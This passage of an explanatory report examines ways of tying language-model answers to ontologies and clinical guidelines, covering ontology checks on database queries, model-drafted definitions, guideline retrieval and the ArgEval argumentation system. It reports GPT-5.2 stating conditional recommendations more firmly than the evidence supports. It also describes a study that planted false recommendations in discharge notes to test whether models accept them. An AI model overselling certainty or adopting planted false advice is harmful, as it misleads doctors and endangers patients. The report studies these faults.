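The levels may also pick out easy questions. If a question closely matches a SNOMED CT entry, the model might have answered it correctly anyway. The researchers could check how accurate the model's first answers were on the questions later labeled "entailed". If that accuracy was already about 95%, the trace identified reliable answers without making them more reliable. A busy doctor could still use the trace to identify reliable answers, provided she knew that it didn't improve them.

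The trace is also short enough for a doctor to look through during a consultation. OA-RAG read about 1,000 tokens of ontology results per question. i-MedRAG, a competing system that searches medical textbooks and articles, averaged about 85% on the same questions when given a large enough input limit, practically the same as OA-RAG. But it read an average of 63,600 tokens of documents per question, too many for a doctor to look through in that time. Textbooks can, however, explain why eosinophils suggest a reaction to a drug, while the halothane entry only names the cause.

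### Placing an ontology in the prompt

A developer can avoid queries and reasoners by pasting the ontology into the prompt. The model then reads the axioms as text and makes any inferences itself.

In *Beyond Statistical Parroting*, Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues tested six models on 51 questions with and without the Pizza Ontology, a teaching example with 100 classes (kinds of thing) and 800 axioms about pizzas and their toppings. They scored each answer by how closely it resembled a reference answer. Adding the ontology in RDF/XML, a common file format, raised the largest Qwen model's score from 45.7% to 60.3%. It lowered the score of the smallest Qwen model, which has half a billion parameters, from 39.7% to 34.7%, and another format lowered it to 12.7%. The format also mattered for large models. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 46.4% with no ontology, 55.2% with RDF/XML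 and 39.7% with OWL Functional Syntax.

These scores measure how closely an answer resembles the correct one, not whether it is correct. A list of pizzas with one wrong name may still score high, and a correct answer in different words may score low. When two people answered the questions independently, their agreement was 48% by a similarity measure and 76% as judged by GPT-4o.

With the ontology pasted in, the largest Llama model improved from 58.7% to 82.7% on questions about named pizzas, such as the toppings of a Margherita, but fell from 46.2% to 36.0% on questions that combine several conditions. Although there were only six questions of the second kind, the pattern is what one would expect if the model can look up facts in the text but has trouble combining them.

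Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, tested a larger version of the idea on Foundation AgenticOS, a platform for business agents that Tuan developed. Their ontology describes job roles, industry concepts and workflows, and the platform converts it to text for the prompt. They gave three models 50 tasks from five industries, including banking and insurance in Vietnam. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4, the main model, averaged 0.58 without context, 0.77 with the ontology, and 0.83 with plain paragraphs from the same source documents.

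For Claude Sonnet 4, the difference between the ontology and the plain paragraphs was not statistically significant on any of the study's four measures. Across all three models, the only significant advantage for the ontology was that Gemma 4's answers fitted the assigned job role more closely. Both kinds of context did better than none, so most of the gain seems to come from the information rather than its formal structure. Tuan and Sanyal argue that the structure has other advantages, since software can check it and use it to enforce approval rules. They haven't yet built the part that would check a model's answers against the ontology.

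Several features of the study favour the platform. The answer key came from the ontology, so an agent that had just read the ontology was likely to score well. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged all the answers, including its own, and no human experts checked its scores. But the plain paragraphs had the same advantage, so their result is harder to dismiss.

The ontology helped most with unfamiliar material. Scores rose by 0.29 for Vietnamese banking and by an average of 0.12 for the three industries outside Vietnam. The model did worse on some familiar concepts. Its score on a question about the combined ratio, an insurer's claims and expenses as a share of its premiums, fell from 0.81 to 0.50. Tuan and Sanyal suggest that the added text displaces what the model already knows, but they haven't tested this.

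Irrelevant definitions can also make a model's answers worse. *Ontology-Guided Neuro-Symbolic Inference* (Labre, 2026) added definitions from OpenMath, an ontology of mathematics, to 500 problems, but only 24.2% of the problems had closely matching definitions. When each model had one attempt per problem, a model specialised in mathematics improved. A general model of similar size improved only after a filter removed the less relevant definitions, and the smallest model got worse with or without strict filtering.

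*Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis* (Lee, Jourdain and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between giving a model a whole ontology and giving it a single entry. GPT-4o-mini was asked to interpret 34 engineering results, many from airflow simulations. It interpreted 41% correctly without help, 56% when a lookup returned the whole ontology, and 91% when the prompt contained only the relevant entry. Without help, for example, it described both smooth flow and flow that had separated from a surface as turbulent, and the entry with the correct ranges fixed nearly all of these errors. However, the test supplied the right entry, while OA-RAG has to find it, and on open questions OA-RAG found everything it needed less than a quarter of the time.

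## An ontology used to check a model's answers

OA-RAG uses an ontology before the model gives its final answer. Developers also use ontologies to reject finished answers that break the ontology's rules. *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (2024) describes a system that checks a model's database queries this way and has the model repair the faulty ones. The paper reports 72% accuracy, with 20% errors and 8% "unknown" results. Those figures don't show how many correct answers the check rejected.

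Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, tested whether rules from the official ontology of UniProt, a large protein database, could identify a model's wrong answers. The rules' flags were correct barely more often than flags placed at random.

### Three answers about Dublin

The study uses knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as short statements such as "Dublin is a city". When a user asks a question in ordinary language, a language model writes a query in SPARQL, a language for searching such databases. The model runs the query and reports the result. Software then uses the ontology to check the query and the entries it matched. If the software finds a violation, the model answers again, and its second answer is final.

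Orzechowski and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with an invented ontology. In it, anything with a birth date or a birthplace is a person, a birthplace is a place, and no city is a person. It has no entry for "population", although the database uses that property.

| Question | What the query asks for | Result of the check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | Dublin's birth date | Flag: Dublin is a city, so it can't be a person | Error caught |
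| What is the population of Dublin? | Dublin's population | Flag: "population" is not in the ontology | False alarm |
| Who founded Dublin? | People born in Dublin | Pass: every term fits the ontology | Error missed |

The first error would have been noticed without the check, because the database has no birth date for Dublin and the query returns nothing. A check is therefore worth having only if it works better than retrying every query that returns nothing. The check misses the third error because it doesn't use the user's question, so it can establish that a query makes sense but not that it matches what the user wanted to know.

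### How a check can make a good system worse

Two rates describe a check:

Catch rate = wrong answers flagged ÷ all wrong answers

False-alarm rate = correct answers flagged ÷ all correct answers

Suppose a check has a catch rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. On the second attempt, the model fixes 40% of the wrong answers that the check flagged and spoils 15% of the correct ones. The effect on 1,000 answers depends on how good the model was to begin with:

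| | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 50 of 100 | 200 of 400 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 20 | 80 |
| Correct answers flagged | 180 of 900 | 120 of 600 |
| Correct answers spoiled | 27 | 18 |
| Net change | −7 | +62 |

With these rates, the check lowers accuracy once the model is right more than about 87% of the time. A developer who adds a check to a weak model and later switches to a stronger one could lose accuracy without changing the check.

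The share of flags that fall on wrong answers also depends on the model. With the same check, it is 22% for the first model and 63% for the second. Random flags would fall on wrong answers 10% and 40% of the time, respectively, so the fair comparison is with random flags on the same answers. A check is no better than random flagging if its catch rate equals its false-alarm rate.

### Results on UniProt

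Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and several open-weight models, each answered 210 questions about UniProt three times. The researchers generated the questions from seven templates and paired each with a query that gives the correct answer. Of the models' answers, 3,383 contained a query that software could check, and 15.5% of these were wrong.

The rules came from three kinds of ontology:

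- The curated ontology is the one that UniProt's own experts publish, used without changes.
- A program mined the second from the data. It recorded which kinds of entry occur with which properties, and accepted any combination that occurs at least five times.
- Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the third kind from the program's summary and a sample of entries, at a cost of under one dollar per ontology. It also wrote three versions from a masked summary, in which meaningless names replaced the real identifiers, to make it harder to copy UniProt's ontology from memory.

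For comparison, the researchers also used a language model as a judge. It read the question, the query, the results and the answer.

| Source of the flags | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty result | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2 | 0 |
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 28 | 5 |
| Mined ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 3 | 1 |
| Model-written, draft 1 | 6.7% | 3.2% | 4 | 22 |
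| Model-written, draft 2 | 8.6% | 6.6% | 6 | 24 |
| Model-written, draft 3 | 43.4% | 24.3% | 70 | 42 |
| Model-written, masked | 5.0% | 1.8% | not run | not run |
| Language model as judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 40 | 83 |

(The numbers fixed and spoiled for the three drafts are calculated from the published percentages.)

The curated ontology's flags were right 17.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% for random flags. The difference of 1.6 points has a 95% confidence interval from −2.3 to 6.3, so it may be zero. The mined ontology's flags were right 29.9% of the time, but it missed more than 90% of errors. Orzechowski and colleagues mention that Google requires its code-checking tools to keep false positives below 10%, whereas about 83% of the curated ontology's flags were false.

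Retrying after those flags still produced a small gain of 23 answers out of 3,383. Much of that gain seems to come from the second attempt rather than the ontology. When the researchers replaced the explanation of the broken rule with "Please re-check your answer", the models fixed about 20 of the same flagged answers and made one correct answer wrong. Retrying a random selection of answers would show how much the flags contribute, but the published results don't include that test.

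The judge was much better at finding errors. Its flags were right 31.3% of the time, but retrying after a flag spoiled twice as many answers as it fixed. The models received the judge's reason for each flag, and they may have abandoned correct answers when that reason was plausible but mistaken. Developers therefore have to measure how retries change the answers as well as how often the flags are right.

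The first three model-written ontologies came from the same model and the same summary, but the first flagged 3.2% of correct answers and the third flagged 24.3%. The masked versions were more consistent, though the model contributed little to them. They contained 87–90% of the mined ontology's statements about which entries go with which properties, and no new ones. The model added between 73 and 759 statements that two classes have no members in common, such as "no city is a person", but these flagged nothing that the other rules had missed. The masked versions' low false-alarm rate is therefore due more to the data summary than to the model's knowledge of proteins.

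The researchers also planted nearly 10,000 faults in correct queries. These results are the study's firmest because the researchers registered their main comparisons before running any test questions. The curated ontology flagged undamaged queries more often than the others, by 8.6 percentage points against the mined ontology and 15.7 against the masked ones. The mined ontology had an advantage because it came from the same data and accepts any common pattern in it.

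The planted faults were also much easier to find than real errors. Retrying whenever a query returned nothing would have caught 79.2% of the planted faults without a false alarm, but it caught only 2.5% of the models' own errors, because those queries nearly always returned plausible results. A developer who tested a check only on planted faults would greatly overestimate how many real errors it catches.

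### Descriptions read as constraints

The curated ontology is poor at checking a model's answers partly because it was written to describe proteins. In the Dublin example, "anything with a birthplace is a person" is a domain statement, which gives the class of things that have a property. A range statement, such as "a birthplace is a place", gives the class of the property's values.

Suppose the database lists James Joyce as a writer born in Dublin, but nobody has entered that writers are people. Under the domain statement, anything with a birthplace is a person. A checker that treats this statement as a description would infer that Joyce is a person. If it treats the statement as a constraint instead, it would flag a correct answer to "Where was James Joyce born?" because the database gives a birthplace for something it doesn't list as a person.

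W3C's *RDF 1.2 Schema* (2026), a draft standard for such statements, permits both readings, leaving developers to decide whether software should use the statements to find errors or to infer new facts. The strict reading also drops the open-world assumption, so anything missing from the ontology is treated as forbidden. For example, a check that requires an entry for every term rejects any query that uses "population", which has no entry.

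These two causes account for most of the 32 false alarms, from four databases, that two annotators reviewed. The annotators confirmed that every flagged answer was correct. They agreed that 17 of the false alarms involved a term missing from the ontology and 11 involved the strict reading of a statement.

On UniProt, the researchers also switched the rules on in stages:

| Rules in use | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
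|---|---|---|
| Class membership only | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| With domain and range statements | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| With an entry required for every term | 18.9% | 16.8% |

The domain and range statements added 4.9 points to the catch rate and 8.2 to the false-alarm rate. Flags from the remaining rules were right 8.0 points more often than random flags. A developer could keep those rules and use the domain and range statements only for inference.

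Some conflicts remain under either reading. UniProt's ontology requires the values of a property called "maximum" to be floating-point numbers, but all 139 values in the data are integers. Five properties that should have a single value have two for some entries. A flag here shows that the ontology and the data conflict, and somebody still has to decide which to correct.

Matching names more carefully doesn't necessarily help. In a private database of nearly a billion statements, most of the data used different identifiers from the ontology. After an expert spent three hours matching 115 terms to the data, the check wrongly flagged 70–85% of correct answers, depending on the model, up from 56–73%, probably because rules that had previously matched nothing now applied.

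### Errors the rules cannot detect

Two annotators also examined 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged, and agreed on the type of error in 41. In 21 of these, the query used the wrong relation, such as searching for people born in Dublin instead of the city's founders. Another 13 had the wrong filter or scope. Almost none of the missed errors would have broken a rule even in a perfect ontology.

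The planted faults included 245 changes of meaning, such as selecting the largest value instead of the smallest. The curated, mined and masked ontologies detected none of them. The judge detected all 41 that it was given, because it could compare the query with the question.

A check also adds less if the model's prompt already contains the same ontology. The share of wrong answers that the curated check caught was 14.3 percentage points lower when the prompt contained the curated ontology than when it contained the mined one. A model given the rules probably breaks them less often, so more of its remaining errors are ones the check can't detect.

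### How far the results apply

The registered comparisons cover one database, one set of templates and one query language. Orzechowski and colleagues treat everything else as exploratory, but false alarms also occurred outside UniProt. For models with enough correct answers to measure, the curated check flagged 23–63% of correct answers on Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, and 21–26% on a company's database. Rhea's ontology has no entries for four properties that each appear at least 15,000 times in the data. The mined ontologies flagged few correct answers on either database.

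The flags were not always close to random. On 170 human-written questions about UniProt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered only 11.8% correctly, and the curated ontology's flags were right 8.7 percentage points more often than random flags. On similar questions about Rhea, the ontology's flags did no better than random.

The researchers also tried the rules behind the 2024 result of 72% accuracy. Together, the eight rules flagged 87.8% of wrong answers on UniProt, but also 90.2% of correct ones. This shows that the rules can't simply be moved to a new database, though it doesn't refute the earlier result, which came from a different system and database. Advice in ordinary prose would be harder to check than a query, because software would first have to turn the sentences into formal statements and could make mistakes.

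### Definitions drafted by models

The ontology itself may now contain text that a language model wrote. Many entries in biomedical ontologies still lack definitions, and a model can draft them quickly. Feng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions*, give an example of a draft that closely resembles the experts' definition but names the pterygoid bone instead of the sphenoid bone. This error would hardly change a score based on shared words.

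They tested drafts for the Disease Ontology and for Uberon, an ontology of anatomy across species, in four steps:

1. A model receives the name of an entry and its parents, and writes a definition.
2. A model extracts relations from the definition, such as "part of" and the name of a body part.
3. Software looks up each relation and name in the ontology. If any is missing, the model writes a new definition, with up to five retries.
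4. A reasoner tests whether the relations contradict the rest of the ontology. If they do, the model revises them.

With Qwen2.5-14B, 67.0% of the drafts for new Disease Ontology entries from 2024 failed the lookup at first, and 37.8% still failed after the retries. Some failures may come from mistakes in extracting the relations rather than in the definition. After extra training on existing entries, the same model failed on 1.6% at first and on none after retries. Qwen2.5 is an old and fairly small model, so current ones may fail less often at first.

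As with medical codes, a definition can pass the lookup and still be wrong. In a set of 973 Uberon entries, only 2.5% of the untrained Qwen model's drafts failed the lookup after retries, but only 11% of the relations first extracted from the drafts matched those the experts had recorded. An unmatched relation isn't always false, however.

The reasoner found no contradictions in the Disease Ontology drafts, but there were few strong constraints for a draft to violate. Only 26 of the 11,454 active entries in the 2023 release were involved in one, such as a statement that two classes can't overlap. In Uberon, the reasoner found contradictions in at most 3% of the drafts. To repair a contradiction, the model changes the extracted relations but not the definition's wording, so the entry can pass the reasoner while the sentence that people read still contains the mistake.

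### Whole ontologies drafted by models

Models do worse when they have to build the structure as well. In *CQ4OE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models sets of questions that an ontology should be able to answer. One question, from an ontology of African wildlife, is "Which plants eat animals?" The question contains the terms "plant", "animal" and "eats", but the ontology also needs a class of carnivorous plants and statements that they are plants and that they eat animals.

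The models' average scores over six subject areas, on a measure that combines precision and recall, were 59.7% for class names, 31.8% for properties, 16.7% for the hierarchy and 15.0% for logical statements. They produced every statement needed for the answer for only 2.1% of the questions. In an ontology of water systems, for example, they missed the chain that a water meter is a meter, a meter is a sensor and a sensor is a device, so a reasoner couldn't conclude that a water meter is a device.

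These scores measure agreement with one reference ontology, so a sensible alternative design would score lower. But even when Li and colleagues counted only logical statements whose terms they could match to the reference, the score was 35.3%. *pro-team at LLMs4OL 2026 Tasks Flagship and Reuse* (2026), an entry in an ontology-learning competition, cites research in which models did better at "is a" links than at domain, range and disjointness statements, which a strict check relies on.

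Adding to an existing ontology seems easier. *OntoExtend* (2026) reports that model-written extensions introduced no serious problems and only a few minor ones, according to OOPS!, a program that scans ontologies for common design mistakes. Such a scan tests how an ontology is built, so an expert is still needed to judge whether the content is true.

In *Specific Domain Ontology Construction Using Large Language Models*, Soares and Wassermann (2026) asked five specialists in ocean-related fields to grade 20 ontologies that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had produced in 2024. The specialists found invented terms, repetition and confused groupings. Two GPT-4 runs from the same starting concept, "Coastal ecosystems", produced 62 and 94 concepts. Those models are long out of date, but the UniProt study found similar variation between drafts by Claude Opus 5.5.

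The choice of model also matters when an ontology is used as a check. On the planted faults and undamaged queries, ontologies written by Opus flagged an average of 10.3% of the correct queries, while those written by two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, flagged about 60%. Orzechowski and colleagues also predicted that an ontology written by a model would tend to miss that model's own errors, but they could test this on only two pairs of models. One result leaned towards the prediction and the other went against it, so it remains unclear whether a developer should use a different model to write the rules.

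## Treatment advice traced to clinical guidelines

An ontology can establish that amoxicillin is a penicillin, but advice not to prescribe it to an allergic patient also needs a rule about what to do. In medicine, such rules usually come from clinical guidelines, in which a panel of experts reviews the research on a condition and recommends how to treat it. Guidelines also record how strongly the panel makes each recommendation and how much it trusts the evidence, but both can get lost before the advice reaches a doctor.

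### The parts of a guideline statement

In 2017 the European Respiratory Society and the American Thoracic Society published a guideline on noninvasive ventilation, which supports a patient's breathing through a mask instead of a tube in the windpipe. Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, summarise several of its statements. One is about patients whose breathing fails after an operation:

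| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Population | Patients with acute respiratory failure after surgery |
| Action | Noninvasive ventilation |
| Strength of recommendation | Conditional |
| Certainty of evidence | Moderate |

The two grades at the bottom follow GRADE, a widely used method for writing guidelines. A strong recommendation is meant for nearly everyone in the population, while a conditional (or weak) one leaves the doctor and patient to decide case by case. Certainty of evidence, sometimes called quality, is how confident the panel is in what the research shows about benefits and harms.

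The grades often go together, but GRADE keeps them separate because they can diverge. Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, examined 59 statements from four guidelines of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) on bowel cancer and bowel growths. Their published totals imply this distribution:

| | High or moderate certainty | Low certainty |
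|---|---|---|
| Strong recommendation | 34 | 10 |
| Weak recommendation | 7 | 8 |

A guideline panel may make a strong recommendation on poor evidence when a condition is dangerous and the treatment does little harm, or a weak one on good evidence when benefits and harms are so close that well-informed patients would make different choices.

### Accurate advice stated too firmly

Maida and colleagues wrote a short patient case for each statement and asked GPT-5.2 what current guidelines recommend. Three specialists then judged whether the answer agreed with the guideline and whether its wording matched the two grades. For the statement above, the answer "Patients with respiratory failure after surgery should receive noninvasive ventilation" would agree with the guideline, but its wording would not match the grades because "should" is too firm for a conditional recommendation.

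| Statements | Answer agreed with the guideline | Wording matched the grades |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 | 91.5% | 74.6% |
| Strong recommendation (44) | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| Weak recommendation (15) | 93.3% | 33.3% |
| High or moderate certainty (41) | 92.7% | 90.2% |
| Low certainty (18) | 88.9% | 44.4% |

GPT-5.2 reproduced weak recommendations as accurately as strong ones, but its wording was wrong for two-thirds of them. (The counts behind the last column add up to 43 or 45 well-worded answers, depending on the grouping, where the total is 44. Slips of that size don't affect the pattern.)

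Maida and colleagues distinguish this fault, which they call overselling or certainty inflation, from hallucination. The cited statement is real and correctly chosen, and the panel did suggest the treatment. The trace fails because the model's wording is more certain than the statement supports.

The researchers then repeated the questions with a prompt that told the model to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence, and to word its answer accordingly. The share of well-worded answers rose from 74.6% to 94.9%. Agreement with the guideline rose from 91.5% to 96.6%, which could be due to chance. The prompt didn't include the grades for strength or quality, so the model had to recall, find or infer them. It also can't have hedged every answer, because hedging would have been wrong for most of the 44 strong recommendations.

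The study used one answer per question, and all three reviewers were among its authors and knew the grades. A developer could avoid depending on a model's choice of verbs by copying the two grades from the guideline and displaying them next to the recommendation. Maida and colleagues similarly suggest an output format that separates the recommendation from the quality of its evidence.

### A benchmark of guideline retrieval

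A system needs the text of the guideline to copy the grades. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) measured what that text adds in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*. They wrote 50 questions, with reference answers, from the German guideline on cancer of the oral cavity, a 156-page document from 24 medical organisations. Seventeen questions asked about the grades of particular recommendations. This guideline has its own scale, with A for "shall", B for "should" and 0 for "may", so "grade B" in a trace would be hard to interpret without the name of the scale.

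The retrieval system searches the guideline by both meaning and shared words. Another model re-ranks the 20 best passages, each about 400 tokens long, and the top five go into the prompt.

Each of five models answered every question both with and without the passages. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers, counting a hallucination when an answer contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or made up specific details.

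| Model | Resolvable citations with retrieval | Hallucination without retrieval | Hallucination with retrieval | Gain in accuracy (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65% | 26% | 2% | 0.36 (not significant) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 52% | 36% | 4% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 51% | 64% | 4% | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59% | 58% | 6% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 28% | 4% | 0.30 (not significant) |
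| All five | 51–89% | 42% | 4% | 0.64 |

A citation is resolvable if it leads to a place in the retrieved text. Without retrieval the rate was necessarily 0%, since a model can't cite a passage it never received. With retrieval, three of the models stayed between 51% and 59%, even though the search had found 92% of the relevant guideline sections. The researchers computed both figures from the system's logs, without human or model judgement. As with the legal tools, a resolvable citation may still not support the claim.

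### What the failed blinding does to the result

Three surgeons also rated the answers and were not supposed to know which ones came from a model with the guideline. Software first removed the citations, because the chapter numbers would have revealed this. Vollmer and colleagues then asked the surgeons to guess whether each answer came from such a model. Of 1,498 guesses, 98.5% were right, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

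Retrieval raised the surgeons' ratings by 0.61 points, but part of that gain could come from surgeons expecting guideline-based answers to be better. Their standards also changed between the first and second rounds of ratings, when the score for a version of ChatGPT with the guideline uploaded rose from 3.80 to 4.78.

The automated judge found almost the same gain as the surgeons, and its scores closely followed theirs. Vollmer and colleagues point out that this agreement could reflect a bias the judge shares with the surgeons. The judge was not told which answers used retrieval, but those answers averaged 264 words against 484 for the others, so the judge, like the surgeons, may have been able to recognise them. Adjusting for length reduced the gain in accuracy from 0.64 to 0.48 points. The researchers treat the log figures as their strongest evidence, followed by the judge's yes-or-no verdicts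 on hallucination, and use the accuracy scores only as support.

In the first round, the surgeons found hallucinations in 1.3% of the answers from Mistral Small without the guideline, and in 7.3% of those from the ChatGPT version that had it. The judge later put the rate for Mistral Small without the guideline at 36%. Vollmer and colleagues regard the two sets of figures as not comparable, but the gap is so wide that the size of the fall in hallucinations from 42% to 4% must depend heavily on what the judge counts. The direction of the change is more certain, because the rate fell in all five models, in 25 further questions on the same guideline (from 32% to 1%) and in 20 questions on a guideline about jaw disease (from 40% to 4%), though the same judge made all these assessments.

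The search was also easy, because it covered a single document that was certain to contain the answer. A hospital's system would first have to identify which guideline applies to the patient. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) found that, when the searched documents were not certain to contain the answer, standard retrieval slightly lowered accuracy on exam-style medical questions, from 71.1% to 70.5% for GPT-4o and from 49.4% to 45.8% for Llama 3.1.

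### Advice that fits the guideline but not the patient

Lu and colleagues built a system for intensive care that chooses between noninvasive ventilation and high-flow nasal oxygen. A predictive model first estimates which treatment is more likely to keep the patient off an invasive ventilator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, then reads the patient's data and notes along with a summary of two guidelines, confirms or changes the choice, and cites the relevant guideline statements.

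Three intensive-care physicians reviewed 20 varied cases, which the researchers had picked to include disagreements between the two models. The advice was consistent with the guidelines in 19 cases, but overall the physicians agreed with it in only 13.

The paper reports that 30% of cases had inaccuracies or omissions in the explanation. That matches the six cases in which the explanation left out important clinical information, but the reviewers also found incorrect content in three cases, all of them clinically significant. Elsewhere, the paper counts 11 cases with errors, more than the nine these two groups could total. The true share therefore lies between 30% and 55%. In two cases, the reviewers judged that the error could cause severe harm or death.

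The model did not recognise some patients' reasons to avoid a ventilation mask, such as vomiting blood, an altered mental state or right-sided heart failure. Lu and colleagues deliberately did not focus the prompt on such exceptions, because many need bedside assessment, and they plan to give doctors a checklist instead. Until then, the system can cite a statement that matches the patient's condition and still give dangerous advice.

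The summary in the prompt also weakened the grades by turning a suggestion into a rule. It keeps the words "conditional recommendation" in brackets for the statement about respiratory failure after surgery, but lists that statement under an instruction to recommend noninvasive ventilation if any of the listed conditions is true.

Among 1,261 intensive-care stays, patients who received the treatment the system would have recommended needed an invasive ventilator less often. The difference was largest among patients for whom it recommended high-flow oxygen. Of the 188 who received it, 24% later needed an invasive ventilator, compared with 53% of the 17 who received noninvasive ventilation. The second group is small, and doctors may have chosen noninvasive ventilation because those patients were already sicker. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and severity, the association was not statistically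 significant.

### Weighing arguments for each treatment

The physicians who disagreed with that system had no way to correct the reasoning for the next patient. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, present a system, ArgEval, that allows this. They tested it on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Most of the work happens before the system sees any patient:

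1. Software splits four guidelines into 67 passages.
2. A language model reads the passages and builds an ontology of treatment options. Under "radiotherapy", for example, it places 60 Gy in 30 sessions and 40 Gy in 15 sessions (the gray, Gy, is a unit of radiation dose). It links each option to every passage that mentions it.
3. For each option, the model writes arguments for and against. It gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1 and a condition under which it applies.

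One argument against surgery applies if the tumour involves a brain area that controls a function such as speech, or if the patient scores below 50 on the Karnofsky scale, a 0-to-100 rating of how well a patient can manage daily life.

For each patient's case, the language model only extracts the facts that the conditions mention. Ordinary software then removes the arguments that don't apply and uses the rest to score each option.

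The model found 179 treatments. The researchers kept nine that appear in at least three of the four guidelines and aren't combinations of other treatments. An oncologist confirmed that these include the most common options. The model had placed the drug lomustine outside the branch for its class of chemotherapy, but this mistake had no effect because later steps don't use the branches.

The source links connect treatments to passages. The arguments have no recorded links, so a doctor who doubts an argument has to look through every passage about the treatment it concerns.

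### How the score works

The software first combines the strengths of all the arguments on one side:

Combined strength = 1 − (1 − first strength) × (1 − second strength) × …

In the more successful versions of the system, every option starts at 0.5, and the score is

Score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (combined strength for − combined strength against)

In this invented example, two arguments favour the 60 Gy course for an elderly patient, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, and two oppose it, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.4. The arguments in favour combine to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 and those against to 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. The score is 0.55, which slightly favours the treatment. If a doctor raises the opposing arguments to 0.7 and 0.6, they combine to 0.88 and the score falls to 0.46.

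The software calculates the score from the arguments it displays, so those arguments are the real reasons for the ranking. A citation or explanation that a model writes after its answer may not show how it reached that answer. But a language model wrote the arguments and extracted the patient's facts, and it could have made mistakes in either step.

The formula can also produce scores a doctor might not expect. Four supporting arguments of strength 0.5 combine to 0.94, even if all four rest on the same trial. An opposing argument of the maximum strength, 1.0, lowers that score only to 0.47, so an absolute contraindication doesn't rule a treatment out. Some versions of ArgEval reduce this problem by adding a second layer of arguments that attack the supporting ones directly. The strengths are a language model's estimates, so a guideline's grades matter only as far as they influence those estimates.

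### Results on 360 glioblastoma cases

Dejl and colleagues created 360 short cases from every combination of four ages, three genetic test results, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations and two sexes. For each case, they labelled each of the nine treatments as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, using rules that an oncologist helped to write and also reviewed.

The best version of ArgEval matched 88.2% of the labels. The same two language models matched 86.3% and 87.8% when asked directly for a score with the guideline passages in the prompt. But ArgEval's 16 versions ranged from 44.3% to 88.2%, and the researchers identified the best one on the same cases they report, so a hospital that picked a version in advance could do much worse.

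The marking was also lenient. A score of 0.5 or more matched "recommended", a score of 0.5 or less matched "not recommended", and a score from 0.25 to 0.75 matched "maybe". An option scored exactly 0.5 when none of its arguments applied, and that score matched all three labels if the ranges are read literally.

ArgEval has a clearer advantage in how much text the model has to generate. The model writes the arguments only once, so even the version that generated the most text produced less than half as much as asking a model about each treatment for each patient.

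### Contesting a step

A doctor can challenge ArgEval's list of treatments, the arguments and their strengths, the facts extracted from the case, or the definitions that specify which facts the model should extract. The researchers demonstrated this on one case, using a version of ArgEval with middling accuracy. It correctly recommended the 40 Gy course of radiotherapy but ranked two unsuitable treatments above temozolomide, a chemotherapy drug that was a possible option.

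| Unsuitable treatment | Cause of the high rank | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy, 60 Gy | Four arguments about patients in good general condition outweighed two in favour of the shorter course for the elderly | Raise the strengths of the two and lower those of the four |
| Surgery | The model didn't infer that a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, met the conditions for advising against surgery | Clarify the descriptions of two facts that the model has to extract |

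These changes corrected the advice for this patient. They also raised the match rate across all cases from 80.1% to 87.8%, because the same arguments and definitions apply to every patient. Correcting an ordinary chatbot's answer usually helps only in that conversation.

The gain from one case is so large partly because the researchers built the test so that a third of the 360 patients have a tumour in the thalamus, which means one correction could improve the advice for up to 120 of them. Real patients vary more. The researchers also made the corrections themselves and left trials with users for later work. A mistaken correction could worsen the advice for just as many patients, so a hospital would have to decide who may change an argument, and should rerun earlier cases before accepting a change.

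### False recommendations in patient records

None of these systems tests whether its source texts are true. Omar and colleagues, whose experiment with made-up medical terms appears in the section on medical codes, studied this weakness in *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* (2026), published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. According to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), one note told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. The researchers also used health claims from social media and 300 invented cases that physicians had checked. In each test, they recorded whether a model accepted the false claim.

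Accounts differ on the scale of the study. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* reports 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, while *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a release from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, reports nine leading models and more than a million prompts.

Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that false advice in discharge notes misled the models more often than false claims from social media. Science-Based Medicine reports that the models accepted only 9% of claims written in the style of Reddit, a discussion site, and attributes this to the casual wording. That explanation holds only if the discharge notes and the Reddit-style posts contained the same claims. However, Becker's Hospital Review describes the Reddit material as widespread health myths, which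 models may reject because their training data contains many corrections of them.

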